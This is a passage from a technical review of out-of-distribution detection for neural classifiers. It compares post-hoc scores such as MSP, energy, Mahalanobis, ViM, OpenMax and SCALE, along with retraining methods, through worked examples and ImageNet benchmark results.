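Both MSP and log-sum-exp rise with the length of the feature vector, but ambiguity affects them differently. An input with strong features of two classes (length 6, midway between the class vectors) has a higher log-sum-exp score but a lower MSP than an input with weak features of a single class (length 2, along that class's vector). If outside inputs mostly have weak features and ambiguous valid inputs have strong ones, log-sum-exp will separate the two groups better than MSP.

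Two experiments support the hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activation exceeded 1. Images of the six training classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about 6. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) found that a digit classifier often produced shorter feature vectors for characters from Devanagari, a script used in India, than for digits, although the lengths for the two groups overlapped considerably.

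Dietterich and Guyer tested this more directly, using photographs in which the outline of each object was known. They trained a network on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. To find out which features responded to the objects, they blurred the objects in photographs of the training classes and left the backgrounds intact. They then took 857 images from outside the training classes and compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for the class that logit represents.

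In the outside image with the lowest score, features that normally respond to the object and favour the class contributed 6.23 less than usual. Features that respond when the object is missing and count against the class lowered the logit by another 1.11. The other two combinations of response and weight together accounted for only 0.18. Across all 857 images, the first group of features explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the outside images with the highest scores, these features contributed more than they do on average in images of the seen class, so those images contained familiar patterns.

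The hypothesis also predicts that a valid object that is mostly hidden should score like an outside one, because its familiar features are missing. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by comparing outside images with blurred images of seen classes. Blurring the seen objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. Those objects still belonged to seen classes, so the score did not reliably distinguish poor visibility from invalidity.

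In the opposite case, an outside object shares features with a seen class. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the result a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake new categories for similar ones they know. Learning more specific features can help. Dietterich and Guyer compared a network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes with one trained on the same ten and 80 others, using only the logits of the original ten for detection. Adding the 80 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886 for detecting ten further classes that were absent from both training sets.

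Their comparison of scores also fits the earlier argument about the mean logit. In the six-class CIFAR-10 test, the largest logit had an average AUROC of 0.883 and MSP had 0.878. The gap was wider but still modest for ten classes of CIFAR-100, where the largest logit had 0.757 and MSP had 0.726. Since the class weights in their networks added up to almost zero, the logits contained little information that the softmax outputs lacked.

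Familiarity explains the experiments better than the probability arguments do, but it differs from validity. A score can measure how strongly an input shows the features of the training classes without measuring how likely an input with those features is to belong to one of those classes.

### What else is needed to calculate validity

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Written as odds, with o again standing for the event that x is an outside input, the earlier formula for validity becomes

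p(s|x) / p(o|x) = [p(x|s) / p(x|o)] × [p(s) / p(o)]

The first bracket is how common such an input is among valid inputs, divided by how common it is among outside ones. The second is the base rate, the ratio of valid to outside inputs in use. Suppose the first ratio is 20. If half of all inputs are valid, the odds are 20 to 1 and the validity is 0.95. If one input in a hundred is valid, the odds are 20 to 99 and the validity is 0.17.

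The density interpretation of the logits requires only p(x|s), although the cross-entropy loss does not make the network learn it. The Latent Cognizance interpretation also requires p(x|o) and the base rate, which the network cannot learn from examples of the seen classes alone.

We can calculate the log-sum-exp score in the simulation with the seen classes A, B and C if we assume that a network outputs the exact conditional probabilities everywhere and that its mean logit is always zero. The score then equals minus the mean log output. The table compares this score with the validity under the two earlier assumptions about outside inputs, which make up 70% of all inputs in both cases.

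| Point | Log-sum-exp score | Validity if outside inputs cluster around (4.5, 6) | Validity if outside inputs spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 6) | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| (4.5, 6) | 1.57 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0), the centre of A | 4.84 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| (40, 6) | 25.0 | above 0.999999 | practically zero |

If outside inputs cluster in the middle, the score ranks these four points perfectly. If they spread evenly, the only point that is almost certainly an outside input gets by far the highest score. The network is the same in both cases, and its conditional probabilities are correct. The score does well in the first case because the outside inputs happen to lie where A, B and C are hard to tell apart.

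The familiarity hypothesis amounts to a similar assumption about p(x|o), namely that outside inputs usually produce weak features. This assumption often holds for photographs, which is why the post-hoc scores are useful, but the classifier's training does not guarantee it.

### Supplying outside examples by retraining

Some methods retrain the network with examples of outside inputs. The oldest approach adds a "none" class, with its own logit a_{K+1}, and labels the outside examples with it. The odds that an input is valid are then the total output of the original classes divided by the output of the extra one. In logarithms,

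log odds of validity = log-sum-exp − a_{K+1}

where the log-sum-exp runs over the original K classes. The logits 9, 1 and 0 with an extra logit of 6 give log odds of 3, or a validity of 0.95. The logits 4, −4 and −5 with the same extra logit give −2, or 0.12. The level of the original logits now affects the loss, because the network must set it relative to the extra logit. A post-hoc threshold on log-sum-exp amounts to assuming that the extra logit would have been the same for every input.

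Dhamija and colleagues describe an early method, due to Matan and colleagues, that keeps the extra logit constant by adding exp(α), for a fixed number α, to the softmax denominator during training. With α = 0, the loss is 0.0006 for a first-class example with the logits 9, 1 and 0, and 0.0186 for one with 4, −4 and −5, so training now favours a higher logit level for valid inputs. But without examples from outside the classes, the loss does not penalise a high level for other inputs.

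A "none" class is trained on outside examples, but it learns validity only for outside inputs like those examples, in the proportion used in training. Tests by Dhamija and colleagues show that it can fail even on characters from an unfamiliar script. They argue that it is also limited because the network has to map all outside inputs to one region of its feature space, however different they are and however much some resemble a seen class.

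Outlier exposure keeps the original K outputs and trains the network to make them equal to one another for outside examples. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write its loss in *AOE* as the usual cross-entropy on valid examples plus a penalty on outside ones. Apart from a constant, the penalty is minus the mean of the log outputs, which is the second part of the log-sum-exp score. Outlier exposure therefore lowers this part for outside examples but does not constrain the mean logit.

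Its outputs combine two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an input occurs in training both as a valid example and as an outside one, and let v be the valid share, after allowing for the weight of the penalty. If q_k is the conditional probability of class k, the best output for that class is

y_k = v q_k + (1 − v)/K

With three classes, an input that is certainly valid but equally likely to be a cat or a dog has a largest output of 0.5. An input that has a 25% chance of being valid, and would certainly be a cat if valid, has the same largest output. MSP therefore measures validity well only when valid inputs are rarely ambiguous.

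Outlier exposure also assumes that equal outputs are the right target for every outside example. Wan and colleagues object that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and that erasing such relations makes detection worse. They replace the equal targets with softened versions of the network's own predictions, using a temperature learned during training. They report that this lowers FPR95 by between 0.64% and 9.11% compared with ordinary outlier exposure across three image datasets. The outside examples used in training must still resemble those the network receives later.

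Dhamija and colleagues use the same equal targets in their Entropic Open-Set loss. They prove that if the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero minimises this loss for an outside example. Their second loss, Objectosphere, pushes the feature vectors of outside examples towards zero and those of valid examples above a minimum length. In effect, it trains the network to have the property described by the familiarity hypothesis. An outside input may then share features with a seen class, as long as those features are weak.

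None of these methods controls what happens far from all the training examples. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show that networks trained with a "none" class or outlier exposure can still become highly confident there. Their method, PreLoad, changes the formula for the extra logit. The logits of the seen classes are weighted sums of the features, but the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights, plus a constant:

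a_{K+1} = u_1 z_1² + … + u_d z_d² + b_{K+1}

The square of a feature eventually outgrows the feature itself. With a single feature z, suppose a seen class has the logit 5z and the extra class has 0.1z² − 5. The seen class wins at z = 10, where the logits are 50 and 5, but the extra class wins at z = 100, where they are 500 and 995. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, under a mild condition on its weights, the extra class eventually wins along almost every ray from the origin.

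This guarantee assumes that any sufficiently distant input is an outside input. It gives no distance beyond which it holds, and it doesn't cover outside inputs whose features are of ordinary size or smaller. PreLoad relies on outside training examples for those inputs, as the other methods do.

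## Which other post-hoc scores exist, and what does each assume?

A post-hoc score usually comes from a method that uses no examples of outside inputs, so it relies on an assumption about how they differ from inputs in the training classes. Some scores assume that the classifier gives several classes similar probabilities when the input is from outside. Others assume that outside inputs produce low logits, or features unlike those of the training data.

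### Undecided inputs and weak evidence

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives one input the logits 6, 0 and 0, and another the logits 5, 5 and 0. The first input shows strong evidence for a cat, and the second for both a cat and a dog. The table compares six scores, with signs chosen so that higher values mean "more valid".

| Score | Logits 6, 0, 0 | Logits 5, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
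| MSP | 0.995 | 0.498 |
| Negative entropy | −0.03 | −0.71 |
| GEN (γ = 1/2) | −0.17 | −1.06 |
| LogitGap | 6 | 2.5 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 5 |
| Log-sum-exp | 6.00 | 5.70 |

The MSP halves, but the log-sum-exp score falls by only 0.30. An input with logits 5.69, 0 and 0 would have the same log-sum-exp score as the ambiguous input but an MSP of 0.993. Ambiguity between seen classes therefore lowers MSP sharply but hardly changes log-sum-exp.

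Which behaviour is better depends on what the ambiguous inputs are. A detector should accept the second input if it is a photograph of a cat beside a dog, since both are valid classes, but reject it if it is a fox that looks a little like both. No score computed from the logits can distinguish these two cases.

### Scores from the softmax outputs

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax outputs are spread:

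H(x) = −[y_1 log y_1 + … + y_K log y_K]

The entropy of the softmax outputs is zero when one output is one, and it reaches its maximum of log K when all K outputs are equal. A detector rejects inputs with high entropy. Unlike the maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy depends on every output. For example, the outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same MSP as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

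Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a version that is more sensitive to small departures from a certain prediction. Their score is

GEN(x) = −[y_1^γ (1 − y_1)^γ + … + y_K^γ (1 − y_K)^γ]

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values make the score more sensitive. With many classes, this sensitivity causes a problem. If γ is 0.1, an output of one in a million adds about 0.25 to the sum, so 900 such outputs add 226. If they all fell to one in ten million, the sum would drop by about 46. Moving from one likely class to two equally likely ones changes it by less than 2. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore include only the M largest outputs.

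Entropy and GEN both assume that valid inputs produce one softmax output close to 1, because the training loss rewards this. They measure how strongly the classifier favors one training class over the others, not whether the input is valid, as the point (40, 6) in the earlier simulation illustrates.

GEN can work with a commercial classifier that reveals only its softmax outputs. Liu, Lochman and Zach also justify ignoring the features by citing neural collapse, the hypothesis that the last layer's features contain very little information beyond the logits. But this hypothesis describes the features of training examples, so an outside input's features may still contain information that the logits lack. The paper's results suggest that they do, since adding information from the features improved detection further.

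### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit score is a_max, the largest logit. It assumes that outside inputs support every class less strongly than valid inputs support their own class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports an experiment in which this assumption failed. An ordinary network was trained on only 500 handwritten digits, and characters from 50 alphabets served as outside inputs. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.056, so it was usually higher for the unfamiliar characters than for digits. With 5,000 training digits, the network classified 97% of test digits correctly, but the AUROC was still 0.59.

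LogitGap, proposed by Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measures how far the largest logit stands above the others on average. If a_(1) is the largest logit, a_(2) the second largest and so on, the score is

LogitGap(x) = [(a_(1) − a_(2)) + … + (a_(1) − a_(K))] / (K − 1)

One post-hoc score assumes that inputs from the training classes have one high logit and many low ones, while other inputs have flatter logits. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a model that matches images with text. They also found that the lowest logits were mostly noise, so they recommend averaging over only the N largest.

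The method chooses the value of N that best separates valid inputs from outside ones. Real outside examples are often unavailable, so it creates artificial ones by blending the features of up to 100 valid images and adding random noise. How well the chosen N works therefore depends on how closely these blends resemble the outside inputs the classifier will receive.

LogitGap ignores the overall level of the logits, just as softmax does, although Liang and colleagues present it as a way to keep information that softmax loses. The logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 12, 11 and 10 both have a LogitGap of 1.5. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their softmax outputs, so we could compute LogitGap from the softmax outputs alone. Any advantage over MSP must therefore come from making better use of the smaller outputs. In a network whose logits always average zero, LogitGap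 over all the classes ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does.

The paper also contains a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more outside inputs than MSP if the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for a thousand classes. At such a high temperature T, softmax is almost linear:

largest output ≈ 1/K + (a_max − mean logit) / (KT)

MSP then ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap does, so the theorem compares two nearly identical scores. The theorem does not cover MSP at its usual temperature of one.

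### Distances from the training features

Other scores compare an input's features with stored information about the training features. The Mahalanobis score, introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the mean features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around those means:

M(x) = −min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

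The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A deviation of 2 from the mean adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first direction, but 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed, with the same covariance for every class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of a trained network and rejected normality at the 5% level. With many examples, a statistical test can detect small departures from normality, so the result shows that the assumption is false but not how much this harms detection.

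*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the Mahalanobis score works almost as well without class information. This suggests that the score measures how typical the features are of the training data as a whole, rather than how confidently the classifier can name a class.

The full method adds a small perturbation to the input and combines scores from several layers of the network. According to *Igeood* (2022), it learns how much weight to give each layer's score from a mixture of valid and outside examples. This version therefore requires outside examples, though it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

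Sun and colleagues assume no particular distribution for the features. They scale every feature vector to length one, find the distance r_k(x) from the input's features to the k-th nearest training features, and use −r_k(x) as the score. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The method assumes that the features of outside inputs point in directions where training features are rare. Scaling discards each vector's length, although under the familiarity hypothesis weak features are an important sign of an outside input.

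Both distance scores are closer to measures of density than of validity, because the distances themselves depend only on valid examples.

### ViM and its virtual class

Different feature vectors can produce the same logits. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that altered images drastically while changing their features almost only along such directions. The altered images looked like none of the training images, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

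ViM looks for unusual features by finding the main directions in which the training features vary. It then splits the features of a new input into a part along these directions and a remainder, called the residual. A long residual means that the input's features vary in ways that training features rarely do. ViM turns the length of the residual, |r(x)|, into the logit of a virtual outside class:

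a_0(x) = α |r(x)|

Adding this logit to the softmax gives the virtual class its own output. Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this output gives the same order as ranking them by α|r(x)| minus the log-sum-exp score. Higher values mean an input is more likely to be outside the training classes.

The formula has the same form as the log odds from a classifier trained with a "none" class, except that ViM computes the extra logit from the residual instead of learning it from outside examples. ViM therefore assumes that the residual and the log-sum-exp score together provide the information the network would have learned from such training.

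The constant α makes the virtual logit equal, on average over a sample of training examples, to the largest ordinary logit. This keeps either logit from dominating the other, but the virtual class's output is then not a probability. An input with ordinary logits of 10, 0 and 0 and a virtual logit of 10 gets an output of about 0.5 for the virtual class, though these values could be typical of training images.

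### How OpenMax produces an "unknown" output

OpenMax also adds an output for unknown classes, but computes that output's logit from the logits of the seen classes. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed it around the observation that the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish. A fooling image made so that the network classifies it as a hammerhead may raise that one logit without the usual rise in the others.

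The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class j, OpenMax averages their logit vectors to get a mean activation vector μ_j. It then measures the distance from each image's logits to this mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest for each class. The Weibull distribution is a standard model for extreme values, and its cumulative distribution function is

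F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j) / λ_j)^κ_j) for d above τ_j

where τ_j, λ_j and κ_j are fitted numbers that set its position, scale and shape. F_j(d) is close to zero for ordinary distances and close to one for distances that would be extreme for class j.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and reduces the top α of them. (This α is a whole number, unrelated to the constant in ViM.) The class ranked i loses the amount

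a_(i) × (α − i)/α × F(d)

where d is the distance from the input's logits to that class's mean. The factor (α − i)/α makes the reduction largest for the top class. OpenMax adds up everything it has removed, uses the total as the logit of the unknown class, and applies softmax to all K + 1 logits. (The algorithm printed in the paper has exp(−…) in place of F, which would take less from distant inputs than from near ones, contrary to the paper's explanation.)

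Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 6, 3 and 1, all three are revised (α = 3), and the input is far enough from every class mean that F is 0.9 for each.

| Class | Logit | Rank factor | Amount removed | New logit | Softmax output | OpenMax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2/3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.947 | 0.098 |
| Dog | 3 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.047 | 0.073 |
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
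| Unknown | | | | 4.5 | | 0.804 |

OpenMax rejects an input if "unknown" has the largest output or if the largest output is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult included the threshold because the logits for an unfamiliar kind of shark may be close to the mean for a known kind, but lower overall.

In one example from the OpenMax paper, a fooling image for "baseball" had a softmax output of 1.0 and an OpenMax output of 0.00. Another example was a photograph of a hammerhead, altered until the network classified it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the altered image, with an output of 0.49 for "unknown". This avoided the wrong label, but the correct label was hammerhead, one of the training classes. After slight blurring, OpenMax classified the image correctly with an output of 0.79.

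### Why the "unknown" output is not a measured frequency

An output of 0.804 for "unknown" would be well calibrated if about 80% of the inputs that received it were from outside the training classes. The procedure doesn't ensure this, because F measures how extreme a distance is compared with those of correctly classified training images. The calculation doesn't use the proportion of outside inputs the model receives in deployment or their typical distances from the class means.

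The result also depends on choices unrelated to the input. The next table shows the example with one of these choices changed at a time and F kept at 0.9.

| Change to the example | Output for "unknown" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Revise two classes instead of three | 0.23 |
| Add 5 to every logit | 0.91 |
| Subtract 10 from every logit | 0.05 |

When OpenMax revises only two classes, "cat" has the largest output and the input may be accepted. The last two rows change only the overall level of the logits, which the training loss does not constrain. Shifting that level equally for every input would not change the Euclidean distances to the class means or the softmax outputs. OpenMax's outputs do change, because it removes a fraction of each logit, and removing a fraction of a negative logit raises it.

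Bendale and Boult suggest using training images and a sample of outside images to search for the number of classes to revise, the number of distances used in the Weibull fit and the rejection threshold. They describe this as setting the basic scale and sensitivity, since nobody can tune a detector on every possible unknown class. The search can make the decisions more useful, but a different sample could lead to different settings and a different "unknown" output for the same input.

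### PostMax and the length of the features

Boult later worked on a simpler score, PostMax. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* that earlier methods based on the Weibull distribution were of limited use because their parameters were hard to choose. PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, a_max / |z|. It then converts the result to a number between zero and one, using a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to correctly classified training images.

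The conversion does not change how inputs are ranked, apart from possible ties at the ends of the scale. Its result is a percentile, not the probability that an input is valid. If the distribution fits well, a score of 0.5 means that half the correctly classified training images had a lower value of a_max / |z|, so a typical valid image would get about 0.5.

Dividing by |z| makes sense if outside inputs have longer feature vectors, which is the opposite of what the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Cruz and colleagues report that outside inputs do have longer vectors in large networks trained on ImageNet. In one such network, the average length was 3.48 for 20 images of one class. For images from five outside datasets that the network assigned to the same class, the averages ranged from 5.26 to 5.92. The outside images activated many features that were nearly inactive for the real class, which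 made their vectors longer.

In a supplement, Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that studies of networks with few classes found shorter features for outside inputs. They suggest that random features are less likely to add up to a strong response in such networks. If a preliminary test shows shorter features, they recommend multiplying by the feature length instead of dividing by it. That test requires outside examples, and its result might differ between kinds of outside input. *COSTARR* (2025) presents a later method that combines a normalised logit with a measure of similarity to the class, and reports better results than PostMax.

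### Changing the input or the features

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), computes MSP at a chosen temperature after altering the input slightly. It moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest softmax output:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log y_max(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the output changes with each pixel. ODIN assumes that the alteration raises the output more for images from the training classes than for other images, so it measures how easily a small change can strengthen the prediction. At high temperatures, the approximation from the LogitGap discussion applies, and ODIN compares the largest logit with the average logit.

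The way ε was chosen weakens the claim that ODIN works without knowledge of outside inputs. Hsu and colleagues explain that the original method tried 21 values on an equal mixture of valid and outside images, and repeated the search for each outside dataset in the benchmark. Their own version chooses ε using only valid images.

ReAct replaces every feature above a limit b with b, then computes the logits and a score such as log-sum-exp as usual. It is based on the observation that inputs from outside the training classes tend to cause unusually high activations in a few units, as *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) describes.

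ReAct sets the limit b from a percentile of the training activations. For example, suppose b is 2 and a logit is the sum of three features. A valid input with features 1.5, 1.8 and 1.6 keeps its logit of 4.9. An outside input with features 0.5, 0.4 and 8 has a logit of 8.9, but ReAct reduces the 8 to 2, which lowers the logit to 2.9. If an outside input instead spreads activations below b over many features, ReAct leaves them unchanged.

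### Recent attempts to correct the scale of the logits

Two methods from October 2026 try to make logits more comparable before computing an energy score. *TriScore*, by Gursoy and Mansard (2026), deals with differences between classes. Some classes receive high logits on most images, so a high logit for such a class is weak evidence about any particular image. TriScore estimates the mean logit m_k of each class from up to 5,000 valid images and subtracts it:

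ã_k(x) = a_k(x) − m_k

Suppose the mean logits for cat, dog and horse are 3, 0 and 0. An input with logits (4, 0, 0) and one with logits (0, 4, 0) both have a log-sum-exp score of 4.04. Subtracting the mean logits first changes the scores to 1.55 and 4.02, because the first input's cat logit is only 1 above its mean, while the second input's dog logit is 4 above its mean.

The subtraction corrects offsets between classes but not between inputs. Adding 5 to every logit of one input still raises its score by 5, so the corrected score, like the original, does not measure validity. The subtraction also changes the relative odds of the classes, so the terms of the corrected score no longer match the conditional probabilities the network learned. Gursoy and Mansard recommend the corrected energy as one part of a combined score rather than as a replacement for the energy score.

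TriScore has two other components. One estimates how far the features would have to move for the leading class to lose its lead over the next four. The other measures how much the softmax outputs change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. TriScore uses valid images to put all three components on a common scale, and gives the most weight to whichever is most unusual for the input. It assumes that flipping and cropping don't change the class, which can be false for digits and text.

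The combination mainly targets valid images altered to fool the classifier, and it ranked only in the middle of the methods compared on ordinary images from outside the training classes. On unaltered valid images, the measure of how easily the top class could lose its lead mostly identified difficult examples.

The method by Kim and colleagues adjusts the scale separately for each input. It builds on SCALE, which multiplies all the features by exp(r) before computing the logits and the energy score. Here r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those above a chosen percentile, so it is higher when many features contribute than when a few dominate. SCALE assumes that valid inputs have a higher r, which was true on average in a network whose features could not be negative.

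In many newer networks, positive and negative features cancel in the sums. If the features are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and only the first counts as large, r is 8/4 = 2. Changing two signs, to 4, −1, 1, −1 and 1, lowers r to 4/4 = 1, although the activity is just as widely spread. Kim and colleagues sum absolute values instead, which restores r to 2.

The method also subtracts a penalty for conflicting evidence. If the features contribute 5, 3 and −2 to the largest logit, the conflicting share is 2/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.2. The method subtracts a multiple of this share from r, on the assumption that evidence for a class is more consistent in valid inputs.

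These changes adjust the scale to match patterns that Kim and colleagues observed in valid and outside images, rather than to recover a probability. In practice, they also bring the energy score close to the maximum logit. In one network, the maximum logit accounted for an average of 97.6% of the score for valid images and 92.3% for outside ones before scaling, and 100.0% and 99.9% after.

It is also not entirely clear why detection improves. With a network called DeiT3-B, using absolute values made r itself worse at separating valid images from outside ones, yet detection still improved compared with the original SCALE.

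## How well do post-hoc scores separate valid from outside inputs?

On ImageNet, the best post-hoc scores detect most outside images that look unlike the training classes, but miss most that look similar to those classes. No score is best for every network, and some that work well on one network do little better than guessing on another.

### Results on ImageNet

A fair comparison requires testing every score on the same network and the same images, and Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to do this. Its ImageNet test has 45,000 valid images and five sets of outside images. Zhang and colleagues class two sets as near the training classes, SSB-Hard (49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger edition of ImageNet) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). They class the other three as far, namely iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures and OpenImage-O (a varied collection).

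For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divided the outside sets by content, with other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse for this, so they called a set near if existing detectors did badly on it. The lower results on ImageNet's near sets are therefore partly due to how "near" was defined.

Kim and colleagues ran 13 methods on ten ImageNet networks under this protocol. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 for ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-B, averaged separately over the near and far sets. ReAct and SCALE both adjust the features before computing the log-sum-exp score.

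| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ConvNeXt-B, near | ConvNeXt-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 / 80% | 0.85 / 61% | 0.78 / 71% | 0.82 / 57% |
| Maximum logit | 0.77 / 80% | 0.89 / 54% | 0.75 / 73% | 0.73 / 67% |
| Log-sum-exp (energy) | 0.76 / 81% | 0.89 / 54% | 0.65 / 84% | 0.53 / 89% |
| ReAct | 0.77 / 75% | 0.93 / 34% | 0.78 / 80% | 0.82 / 72% |
| SCALE | 0.81 / 70% | 0.96 / 18% | 0.65 / 92% | 0.64 / 92% |
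| SCALE as revised by Kim and colleagues | 0.82 / 69% | 0.96 / 18% | 0.79 / 75% | 0.91 / 45% |

On ResNet-50, with the threshold set to keep 95% of valid images, SCALE rejects 82% of the far images and MSP rejects only 39%. The near sets are much harder. On SSB-Hard, each of the 13 methods accepts at least 74% of the outside images on all ten networks.

### The ranking depends on the network

Log-sum-exp does better than MSP on the far sets with ResNet-50. With ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC on those sets is 0.53, close to chance, while MSP gets 0.82 from the same logits. Exponential Latent Cognizance ranks inputs exactly as log-sum-exp does, so its AUROCs are the same.

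The next table gives the AUROC averaged over all five outside sets for five of the ten networks. It includes the Mahalanobis score, which uses the features rather than the logits.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp | SCALE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
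| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| BEiTv2-B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Log-sum-exp had a higher AUROC than MSP on only three of the ten networks: MobileNetV2 and two ResNets, whose features cannot be negative. The advantage Liu and colleagues found for the energy score in 2020, on a ResNet-family network, therefore does not hold for most newer designs.

The maximum logit beat log-sum-exp on all ten networks. Rearranging the earlier identity for the logarithm of the MSP gives a possible reason:

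maximum logit = log-sum-exp + log MSP

The maximum logit therefore combines the other two scores. On the seven networks where MSP did better than log-sum-exp, the maximum logit performed between the two. On the other three, it beat both. The overall level of the logits, which the training loss doesn't constrain, may help detection in some networks and add noise in others. That would explain the pattern, but the tables don't establish it as the cause.

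ASH sets the smaller features to zero and enlarges the rest. Its average AUROC is 0.90 on ResNet-50 but 0.23 on ViT-B/16, where it usually scores outside images higher than valid ones.

The ranking of scores also depends on the training data. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE averaged 0.86 and MSP 0.90, the reverse of their order on ResNet-50. Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks and found that SCALE was best on ResNet-50, GEN on RegNet, and CADRef on both transformers. CADRef compares an input's features with the averages for its predicted class, treating features that support the prediction separately from those that count against it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no method was best on every dataset.

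Published average results are a poor guide to which score suits a new network. Testing the scores on that network would help, but this requires examples of the outside inputs it will receive.

### Ambiguous valid inputs and confident mistakes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix these problems, because training a classifier only on its own classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They tested 14 ImageNet networks on Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger edition of ImageNet, in classes that don't overlap with the thousand training classes.

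At the threshold that accepts 95% of valid images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of the outside images. The maximum logit, entropy and energy scores each accepted more than 60%.

Separation is poor partly because some valid images fit several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6. In theory, ambiguity should hurt log-sum-exp less than MSP, but the multi-label images looked more uncertain than other valid images on a variety of scores.

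Other errors come from outside images that get confident outputs. For the "striped" class in Textures, the scores did about as well as guessing, because the networks gave striped images outputs as confident as those for valid images. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its outputs for dogs covered the same range as its outputs for trucks, even though the pictures were clear. The features that separate cars from trucks evidently put the dogs on the truck side, and nothing in the training task penalized this.

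They also tested a language model, BART, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each score accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and 83% to 88% from QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence of failure because its pairs have the same three possible labels, so a measure of validity should accept them, even though the sentences are photo captions, unlike much of BART's training text. The QNLI result is better evidence because the task is different: each pair is a question and a sentence that may answer it.

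### How much information is in the features?

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from valid and outside images having the same features. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using features from both, whereas a post-hoc score cannot be trained on outside images. They treated one minus the classifier's AUROC on new images as the error that no choice of score could remove.

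On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 0.05 for the largest network they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so it is too strong to call the error irreducible, as they do.

The best existing scores did consistently worse than this linear classifier, so the features contained useful information that the scores missed. Li and colleagues recovered some of it by computing the Mahalanobis score from only the directions that worked best for a particular outside set. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 0.10 on four ImageNet networks. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing what the outside inputs look like.

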